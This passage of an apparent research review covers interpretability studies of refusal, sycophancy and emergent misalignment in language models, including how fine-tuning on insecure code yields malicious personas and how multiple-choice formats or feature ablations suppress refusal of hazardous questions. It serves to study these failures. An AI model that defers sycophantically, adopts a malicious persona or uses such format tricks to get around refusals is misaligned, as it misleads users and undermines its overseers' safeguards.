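*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A base model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so once a reply has opened with "I can't help", even the base model gives the rest of a refusal high probability. Suppose it gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.9. The loss is 3.9 on the first token but only 0.1 on each of the others, which leaves little to learn after the opening. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that the effect of training stays concentrated on the early positions over a fixed number of steps. The result covers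 supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

This explanation depends on the format of the refusal. The base model should assign a lower probability to a refusal after a neutral overview, so with extended refusals much of the loss should shift to the point where the refusal begins.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows such a shift in a related format. Its model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a token that marks its decision, and then its reply. The difference between the predictions of this safety-trained model and those of an unaligned one was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The training format therefore seems to affect where in the output the predictions change, although the experiment tested the whole design and doesn't isolate the effect of the decision token.

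The training method can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, 2.7 times as high. The researchers describe this as deeper alignment. But total suppression over the whole reply was also about 3 times as high, so the staged version increased suppression at nearly all positions without shifting it toward later ones.

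All of these studies measured outputs, which can be misleading about what happens inside the model. At the thirtieth token of a refusal, for example, the trained and base models may predict the same next word even if their activations are quite different. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, activations at the inserted header tokens separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply went on. The model therefore still represented harm after the opening, even if it tended to refuse only at the opening.

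### Refusal tokens and category markers

Developers can also make the decision explicit. A refusal token is a special marker that they place before every refusal in the training data, usually with a different marker before helpful replies. The finished model produces one of these markers first. The developer can then read the probability of the refusal token and apply a rule such as

refuse if p(refusal token | prompt) > τ

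Raising the threshold τ makes the model refuse less often without retraining it. If each type of refusal has its own marker, the developer can set a different threshold for each type.

This format puts the visible choice at a single position. The activation at the last template token has to predict the marker, and every later token can attend to it. The computation that leads to the choice may still involve many layers and components.

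Markers could also affect the number of directions, through the same mechanism as repeated opening words. Putting the same marker before every refusal should concentrate refusal in fewer directions, even if the text after the marker varies. Using several category markers should spread it over more directions. Labunets did not test this prediction on models trained with refusal tokens.

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, studied a version of Llama-3 8B that other researchers had trained with markers for categories such as violence and self-harm. They found separable directions for the different categories inside the model. Steering along these directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

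The researchers credit the marker training with producing the separation, but their method of computing the directions may also contribute. Their published code appends category markers to the prompts used to compute the directions and takes activations at the final token. If that token is the marker, some separation is inevitable, because different tokens start with different vectors.

Refusal directions can also differ by category in models without such markers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that most pairs had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6, and that several pairs were almost perpendicular. Category markers might still push the directions further apart.

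A matched comparison could settle this, but neither study provides a clear one. The original work on refusal tokens measured refusal behavior but not activations. Alagharu and colleagues' code includes a script for comparing steering vectors between models, but their summary of the findings gives no result for an otherwise identical model trained without markers.

### Requiring a single-letter answer

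Fixed text in the prompt can also restrict the form of the reply. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in the WMDP benchmark. They asked each question in two forms, one requiring a single letter and one asking for an open answer. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in open form as on questions they had never refused.

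The format also changed how closely Llama's activations aligned with the refusal direction. At layer 11, where the direction was strongest, the average cosine similarities were:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions, single letter required | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open answer | 0.11–0.12 |
| Clearly harmful requests | about 0.34 |

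The WMDP rows cover questions that Llama refused in more than half of its open answers. The researchers measured these activations at the first template token after the message, so the refusal signal was already weaker at the start of the template. In Qwen, the difference had the same sign but was close to zero, and the comparison included only 67 questions that it had refused.

The instruction to reply with a letter mattered more than the list of options. In Llama, adding it lowered the probability of "I", the usual first token of a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that only described the question as multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Part of the drop to 0.05 is expected, because asking for a single letter makes "I" less likely after any question. The cosine similarities suggest that more than the first word changed, but the two formats also had different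 system prompts (the general instructions at the start of a conversation). The researchers tested the parts of the prompt separately only for their effect on token probabilities.

They also found some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, ablating the ten attention heads that most favored the answer letters raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. Ablating the ten heads restored only a small part of the refusal signal, and it did not work in Qwen.

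In safety evaluations, multiple-choice scores on WMDP therefore mainly measure what a model knows. A model that answers correctly might still refuse the same question from a user. The study doesn't show that format changes where training stores refusal, because the same weights produced both sets of results. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to decline by choosing a letter and another to decline in prose, then examine both copies in both formats. If the same difference between the copies appeared in both formats, it would come from their training. A change that both copies showed when the test format switched would be a run-time effect.

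### Several directions at one position

Fixed text gives a model a dependable place to gather information, and the template experiments suggest that models use it. This localizes the information by token position, but it is little evidence of how many directions are involved, because the activation at a single token can hold many separate signals.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found two refusal-related directions at the last template token of Gemma-2 9B. One separated harmful requests from ordinary questions, and the other separated ordinary questions from questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252 at layer 20, an angle of about 75 degrees. The angle alone is weak evidence because the researchers fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category, and a linear classifier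 can always separate so few prompts in 3,584 dimensions.

Their ablations are more convincing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, and removed the 250 features most closely associated with each category. Removing the features for harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100 to 55 percent, but left refusal of questions about the model at 100 percent. Removing the features for questions about the model cut refusal of those questions from 100 to 35 percent and left refusal of harmful requests at 95 percent. Each category had at most 20 test prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the two kinds of refusal clearly did not depend on the same features.

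So one position can hold several directions. The same direction can also be useful at many positions, as Leong and colleagues showed by moving a probe from the template into the reply. A template or marker could therefore concentrate a decision at one token without reducing the number of directions involved. To test whether this fixed text also affects that number, researchers would need to train matched models with and without it and measure how many directions refusal depends on at each position.

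## Sycophancy in short answers and open conversation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model might give up a correct answer when the user pushes back, agree with a false claim, or praise the user. These behaviors can occur separately. For example, a model might call a question brilliant and then answer it correctly.

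Unlike the work on refusal, most research on sycophancy has varied the format used to elicit or measure the behavior, not the format of the replies that a model trains on. Researchers ask an already trained model for a letter, a short answer or a whole conversation. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about training formats.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and praise share a representation. They wrote arithmetic problems and simple factual questions in which the user proposes an answer, varying whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement (repeating a false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one)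 and praise.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

Steering along each direction mostly changed the intended behavior. The figures are averages over all layers, in percentage points:

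| Model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
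| Llama-3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement had little effect on whether the model agreed with correct claims. This suggests that the direction represented deference rather than falsehood, even though sycophantic agreement always involved a false statement in these tasks. A direction that simply made the model say false things should also have stopped it from agreeing with correct claims.

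Two further tests used less controlled settings. On misleading questions from TruthfulQA, steering Qwen3 30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behavior. In SYCON-Bench, a user presses a false belief over several turns without a fixed template. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. The number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic-agreement direction and by 0.10 with the genuine-agreement direction.

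The first comparison is a thirteenfold difference, but the effect is still small, at a quarter of a turn. For this test, Vennemeyer and colleagues also computed new directions from SYCON-Bench replies. The two kinds of agreement may therefore be separable in both formats, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction from the short templated answers works in open conversation.

Responses with similar wording can differ in their internal representations. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode with 57.8 percent accuracy, while a linear classifier given the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The modes also responded most strongly to different inputs, so some of this separation may reflect the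 situations rather than how the model defers.

Length is another possible confound in open conversation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared models that gave in on facts with models that gave in on opinions. The researchers trimmed each reply to the part that showed whether the model had given in, then balanced the average length of sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations. This makes length a less likely explanation for any difference in activations, but the trimmed replies still contain the agreeing words.

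### Readable in many places, steerable in few

A model may represent sycophancy in many components even if only a few offer a good way to control it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that first answer a question correctly and then hear that the user doubts the answer. They measured

sycophancy rate = (correct first answers that became incorrect) / (all correct first answers)

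In Gemma-3 4B, probes distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic exchanges with up to 99.6 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 percent in the MLPs. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. But steering those heads away from sycophancy worked better than steering the other parts:

| Intervention | Gemma-3 4B sycophancy rate (%) | Llama-3.2 3B sycophancy rate (%) |
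|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |

The result is much clearer in Llama, though a random direction produced about a third of the reduction there. The advantage was also smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering the heads lowered Llama's rate from 63.9 to 58.8 percent, and the instruction lowered it to 58.3 percent.

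This is evidence that the useful places to intervene are localized to a few components, but weaker evidence that sycophancy itself is. Genadi and colleagues could steer heads in several layers together but mainly steered the residual stream one layer at a time. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement through the residual stream, using difference-in-means directions instead of probes, so steering it doesn't require intervening on attention heads in every model and task.

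The heads with the most accurate probes attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own agreeing phrases. In the examples, sycophantic replies open with words such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so a probe with access to those words could be highly accurate without detecting any earlier decision to give in.

Steering sometimes changed the model's final answer without removing the agreeing language. In one case, when asked whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the steered Gemma model still apologized and told the user they were correct to question it, but then repeated its original, correct answer.

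### A direction that failed its checks

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B trivia questions and challenged their answers in four ways. They looked for sycophancy in activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied to the challenge. They computed a direction from cases where the model gave up a correct answer and cases where it held firm on the same question.

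In an early version of the experiment, the direction for Qwen did little better than guessing on questions that weren't used to compute it, with an AUROC of 0.53. The researchers had first scored it on the same 52 cases, from 13 questions, that they used to compute it, and got an AUROC of 0.81. That score was misleadingly high because 52 cases are very few for a space of 1,536 dimensions, so a direction can fit them closely without working on new questions.

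For the full experiment, their validation had three parts:

1. Leave out every case from one question, compute the direction from the other questions, and score the cases left out. Repeat this for each question.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the whole analysis, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
3. Use the same method to distinguish prompts with pushback from prompts without it, to check that the method can find a difference that certainly exists.

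The researchers decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to exceed the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations. The best AUROC was 0.582 for Qwen, slightly above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and 0.548 for Llama, below its threshold of 0.581. The method perfectly distinguished prompts with pushback from those without it.

That last check was easy because the two kinds of prompt contained visibly different text, so it doesn't show that the method could find a subtle signal. In the matched comparison, the models always chose their most probable next token, so the same question with the same pushback always led to the same answer. A model could give in once and hold firm once on a question only if the pushback differed. Every within-question comparison therefore included a difference in pushback style, which could have obscured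 a weak common signal.

The style of pushback clearly affected behavior, and not in the same way for both models:

| Pushback | Qwen gave up a correct answer (%) | Llama gave up a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| User claims to be an expert | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| User is upset | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1 | 45.1 |

Simple doubt worked significantly better than an emotional appeal on Qwen, and the reverse was true for Llama. A test that uses only one kind of pushback could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for another kind. These results exclude replies that abandoned the original answer without choosing another, which made up 8.2 percent of Llama's replies and 1.4 percent of Qwen's.

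The failed search is compatible with Genadi and colleagues' success. Genadi and colleagues used larger models, their best interventions acted on attention heads, and words in the reply may have helped their probes. Aamir and Bin Adil tested only one position in the residual stream and did not try steering. Their result is good evidence against a strong, easily readable direction at that position in these two models, but sycophancy could still depend on particular heads, several directions, or activations that arise after the reply begins.

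### Adding spoken agreement to the examples

A steering direction also depends on how the example replies express agreement. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B by challenging its answers to multiple-choice questions. They found a steering direction by comparing paired sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and the direction was more effective when they added a short statement of agreement or disagreement to the replies.

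There are two plausible reasons. A single letter might contain little information about why the model chose it, so the extra words could make a general tendency to defer easier to detect. Or the extra words could add a direction for phrases such as "You're right", which makes the model change its answer because a changed answer naturally follows such phrases.

Some of the evidence favors the second explanation. When another language model described the tokens that most strongly activated the new direction, it mentioned agreement or stance only for the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to compute it. For later layers, its descriptions mostly concerned formatting and sentence boundaries, as they did for the other directions tested.

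But the direction affected more than phrasing. During preference training, the researchers penalized the model when its preference between two replies depended on this direction. With the most effective version of the penalty, the model kept nearly all the benefits of preference training on general benchmarks without becoming more sycophantic, which the researchers measured by counting changed answers rather than apologies.

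So the direction has some connection to the behavior, though possibly only through the agreeing phrase. Researchers could test this by pairing each opening, "You're right" and "I disagree", with both a changed answer and the original answer. A direction for changing the answer should distinguish the two answers regardless of the opening.

Fel and colleagues also found that detecting a property differs from changing its influence. In an image-classification experiment, penalizing reliance on a difference-in-means direction gave about 90 percent accuracy on the hardest group of images, compared with about 80 percent for penalizing reliance on a probe's direction. If this carries over to language models, it may partly explain why Genadi and colleagues' residual-stream probes were highly accurate but steered poorly.

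### Different tests, different trends

The format of a test can affect conclusions about when sycophancy develops. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of models at several stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, all three were less sycophantic than their base models on one test and more sycophantic on the other two:

| Sycophancy in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning (%) | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
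|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pushback | 65.9 → 53.4 | 78.4 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 50.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion, given two options | 71.4 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 84.8 |
| Validates or accommodates the user in open advice | 41.2 → 76.6 | 52.9 → 83.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused only some of these changes. SmolLM3 also went through mid-training, a stage between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's pushback score from 24.5 percent at the end of mid-training to 53.4 percent, and lowered its opinion score from 96.1 to 91.8 percent.

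The three tests cover different forms of sycophancy as well as different formats, so format alone doesn't explain why their results disagree. Also, in at least two of the tests, the base models received plain prompts without a chat template.

Later preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is already present after supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, preference training raised their pushback score by just 3.3 points, but Fel and colleagues describe a significant increase at that stage. The two groups used different questions and kinds of pushback.

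The share of answers a model changes can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that it combines how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose two models favor the correct answer over the user's by 1 and 3 units of log-odds, and the user's claim moves both 2 units toward the user's answer. The first model changes its answer and the second doesn't, although the claim influenced them equally. According to the paper, training after the base-model stage changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than it changes how far the claim moves them.

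Forced labels can also give a misleading measure of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues asked models whether the writers of 2,000 posts about personal conflicts were at fault, allowing only two labels. Readers had judged every writer to be at fault. The base version of SmolLM3 sided with the writer in 0.2 percent of cases and the base version of OLMo 3 in 99.7 percent. Each model gave almost the same label every time, so the difference doesn't show that OLMo 3 is more sycophantic.

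Swapping the answer options can detect some of these cases. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in both orders. Even with this check, all three models were more sycophantic in a multi-round test than in a single-round test.

Open answers avoid label preferences but are harder to score. When Aamir and Bin Adil searched replies for the correct answer instead of asking a language model to judge them, their estimate of how often models gave in was 18 to 24 percentage points too low. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". Tone can also cause errors. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a test of social sycophancy flagged almost all human replies as validating or more positive after they were rewritten in a more receptive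 style.

### Steering a letter and steering a conversation

Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of one steering direction on forced choices and on open replies. They used 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model must choose option A or B. The paired answers to each question differed only in the letter, and they computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at that letter. They made A the sycophantic option in exactly half the pairs so that the direction would not represent a preference for one letter. They then tested the direction on 300 other questions of the same kind and on 20 open prompts, such as a user asking for confirmation that shaving makes hair grow back thicker. For forced choices, they divided the probability of the sycophantic letter by the total probability of both letters. For open replies, a language model scored sycophancy from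 0 to 100.

| Model | Test | Steered away from sycophancy | Unsteered | Steered toward sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Forced choice (%) | 56.6 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Open replies (score) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Forced choice (%) | 65.5 | 80.2 | 69.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Open replies (score) | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Forced choice (%) | 59.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
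| Tülu 3 8B | Open replies (score) | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Steering toward sycophancy made open replies much more sycophantic in two of the three models, but in all three it lowered the share of forced choices that were sycophantic. Two thirds of the forced-choice questions offered the options "Agree" and "Disagree". Strong steering tended to make models choose "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree" because the user disagreed with the statement. The unsteered models already chose the sycophantic option about 80 percent of the time, which left more room for the score to fall than to rise.

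Reversing the order of the options helped separate the effect of the word from that of the letter. In SmolLM3, steering toward sycophancy raised log P(A) − log P(B) by 3.53. The same steering lowered it by 1.41 when the options were reversed. If these effects simply add, about 2.5 of the original 3.53 came from a shift toward the word "Agree" and 1.1 from a shift toward the letter A. The other two models did not show such a clear reversal.

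The effect of steering also depended on which positions were changed. In SmolLM3, changing only the prompt's activations pushed the model toward A almost as much as changing every position (3.36). Changing only the reply's activations reduced the push to 0.16 and left a small effect on sycophancy in the expected direction. The same happened in Tülu 3 but not in OLMo 3. Most of the misleading result in SmolLM3 therefore came from changing how the model processed the question, although the researchers had computed the direction at the answer.

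Steering with the sycophancy direction raised scores on open replies more than random changes of the same size did, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect. At layer 15, where steering worked best in all three models, the sycophancy direction raised the average score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3, 27.0 in Tülu 3 and 7.2 in OLMo 3. Random directions changed it by between −3.6 and +4.0 points.

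Every open prompt ended by asking for agreement, so a general tendency to agree would count as sycophancy every time. The forced-choice test exposed this problem because it included users whose views made "Disagree" the sycophantic answer. The open test might look better partly because it had no such cases.

### Does steering reduce sycophancy or agreement?

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) addressed this by presenting both sides of each topic. If a model agrees with one user that cats are better than dogs and with another that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to both. If it agrees that the Earth is round but not that the Earth is flat, its agreement is probably genuine. The prompts asked Llama-3 8B to act as a friend having a casual chat, answer yes or no, and then explain.

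Buchan took the difference between the model's average layer 8 activations before it disagreed and before it agreed, then used that difference to steer the model toward disagreement. Sycophantic agreement, measured on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, fell by 89 percent from a starting rate of 93.2 percent. Agreement with correct factual statements also fell, but only by 14 percent, from a starting rate of 95.7 percent.

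The two kinds of agreement occupied fairly distinct sets of directions inside the model. But the steering direction overlapped with both sets about equally, so the overlap can't explain why steering had such different effects. Buchan suggests that the difference might arise as the model writes its reply, or within attention heads whose separate signals are hard to see in the residual stream.

The two experiments constructed their directions differently, which may explain why Buchan's lacked the selectivity that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, so the direction included agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. The choice of comparison may matter as much as the length of the answers.

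In Buchan's experiment, the activations before the reply predicted agreement on new topics with an AUROC of 0.81, far better than in Aamir and Bin Adil's trivia experiment. However, differences between topics, such as whether a statement was plainly false, could have helped Buchan's prediction. Aamir and Bin Adil removed that advantage by comparing cases from the same question.

Framing also had a large effect. Agreement on the same topics was 93 percent in casual conversation, 5 percent with a neutral prompt, and 2 percent when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert. With weaker steering, agreement with correct facts fell by 3 percent in the casual setting but from 100 to 70 percent with the neutral prompt. All three prompts asked for a yes or no and an explanation, so even tests with the same output format can give very different results.

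### The missing training experiment

None of these studies trained matched models on the same sycophantic content in different formats. Yang and colleagues came closest because they compared training stages and measured how strongly individual datasets activated the sycophancy direction. But those datasets differed in subject, source and purpose as well as format.

A direct experiment would start from one chat model and one set of questions, each with a user's opinion or claim. Three copies would learn to side with the user in different ways:

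- Bare verdicts, such as "Yes" or "No".
- The same verdicts followed by an explanation.
- The same judgments and explanations in varied prose, without a standard opening.

Comparing the first two copies would test the effect of adding an explanation, and comparing the second and third would test the effect of varied wording. If Labunets's argument about first tokens is right, sycophancy should be more concentrated in the first two copies, because their replies nearly always open with one of two words. A fourth copy could give its explanation before its verdict, as in reasoning-first refusal training.

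The users in the questions should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and the sycophantic verdict should be "No" as often as "Yes". Otherwise the copies could learn to agree in general or to prefer one word. The researchers would also need to match the copies on how often they are sycophantic and how much text they train on.

Researchers could then test every copy with single letters, short answers and open conversation. Activations at the end of the prompt would be especially useful because all the copies would have processed the same text by then. The main question is whether the copy trained on bare verdicts would depend on fewer directions or attention heads than the copy trained on varied prose, regardless of the test format.

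This design covers only sycophancy that models learn from visibly sycophantic replies. A language model labeled fewer than 1 percent of the examples in OLMo 3's preference data as sycophantic, and Fel and colleagues suspect that OLMo 3 learned sycophancy from subtle differences between replies by a stronger and a weaker model. If so, the wording of openly agreeing replies may have had little effect on how OLMo 3 became sycophantic.

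## Misaligned personas trained as advice or as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on misaligned personas that is close to the one missing for sycophancy. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, then compared models trained on each version. The format affected how misaligned the models became and which direction in their activations was associated with the misalignment. They did not test whether format also affected how many directions the misalignment depended on.

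### Emergent misalignment and the persona account

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent of answers on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a planned set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

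That control suggests that what matters is what the code implies about its writer. On one view, the model already represents many kinds of character from pre-training, and fine-tuning strengthens the ones that would produce the training replies. Each reply then works like evidence:

new odds of a malicious writer = old odds × p(reply | malicious writer) / p(reply | careful writer)

Suppose the odds that a writer is malicious rather than careful start at 1 to 99, and a malicious writer is 100 times as likely to include a security hole the user didn't ask for. After one such reply, the odds are about even. If the user had asked for insecure code for a course, both writers would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly change. Strengthening a malicious persona during fine-tuning makes the training replies more probable, which lowers the loss, even though fine-tuning doesn't calculate these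 odds explicitly. The persona then affects answers on other topics too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) adds that models learn the general solution rather than just the narrow task partly because the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for these personas in a model's activations. In *Persona Vectors*, they took the activations under a system prompt telling the model to be evil and subtracted those under a prompt telling it to be kind. According to Li and colleagues, Chen's team found that narrow fine-tuning shifted personas broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment.

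In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that became more active after training on incorrect advice or insecure code, and steered the model with each. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones, whether the training data were advice or code.

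Although the models shared a persona feature, their overall mix of features differed by training dataset. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and those trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern.

Training can also weaken features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the feature that lost the most activity after training on bad advice. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. In chat text, this feature is most active at the end of the marker that opens each assistant reply, close to where refusal directions are usually strongest. Several other weakened features were related to answering questions or giving advice. Bad advice might weaken them more directly than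 bad code does, which would be one way that output format affects where misalignment is represented.

### Do different datasets lead to the same direction?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on different harmful data end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. They computed it as a difference in means over a misaligned model's activations. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between directions from different models were mostly above 0.8.

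Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar convergence in attention heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activations toward the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

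Those heads affected how often the copies gave misaligned answers. When the researchers replaced the top five heads' outputs with the original model's, the rate fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 percent, respectively. The test used only nine prompts, and the researchers did not rank MLPs, so it doesn't show how much of the misalignment comes from attention heads overall.

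All three copies learned from advice. The agreement between them could therefore reflect a common persona, a common format, or both.

### Rewriting advice as code and code as advice

Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets to separate format from content. Two were originally conversational, one containing bad medical advice and the other unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for badly played music. The third was insecure code. In the rewritten aesthetic data, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence the assistant gave in the chat version. In the rewritten code data, the user asks for a simple way to do a programming task, and the assistant recommends an insecure one.

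Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent across the models and datasets tested. The effect of turning insecure code into advice is less clear. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that advice data caused significantly more misalignment than code data with the same meaning, but their results caption says that misalignment dropped when advice became code "and vice versa". If the caption is right, rewriting in either direction reduced misalignment, so the drop might come from something lost in the rewriting rather than from the format itself. The overall average doesn't show which explanation is correct.

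The way the test scores answers could also have contributed to the drop. Wang and colleagues also found less misalignment after training on code than on advice. They suggest this is partly because code-trained models tend to answer in code, which their grader doesn't count as misaligned, and attribute the rest to differences in how they generated the data rather than to anything inherent in code. Similarly, a model trained on advice rewritten as code might answer a question about boredom with a Python function and be scored as less misaligned, even if it had become just as malicious.

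Rewriting code as advice can also change what a reply implies about its writer. In one example, the original code checks web addresses with a flawed pattern and doesn't mention the flaw. In the advice version, the assistant mentions the flaw and tells the user that fixing it would be needless fuss. The advice is much stronger evidence of a careless or malicious writer, so under the persona account, we would expect training on it to produce more misalignment even if format itself had no effect.

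Reply length is another possible confound. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe replies were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, which showed that the difference in length had made the recovery look more lasting than it was.

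A 50 percent drop is also not unusually large for a change in training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different selections of 5 percent of the same harmful data. One selection led to a misalignment rate of 20 percent and another to 60 percent. If rewriting happened to weaken the most influential examples, it could have had a large effect even though the topics stayed the same.

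### How similar the directions are

Li and colleagues then computed misalignment directions for models trained on different data and compared them at every layer:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 | +0.73 to +0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to +0.02 |
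| Olmo-3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 | +0.09 to +0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic chat | +0.80 | +0.74 to +0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same data as code | +0.46 | +0.36 to +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

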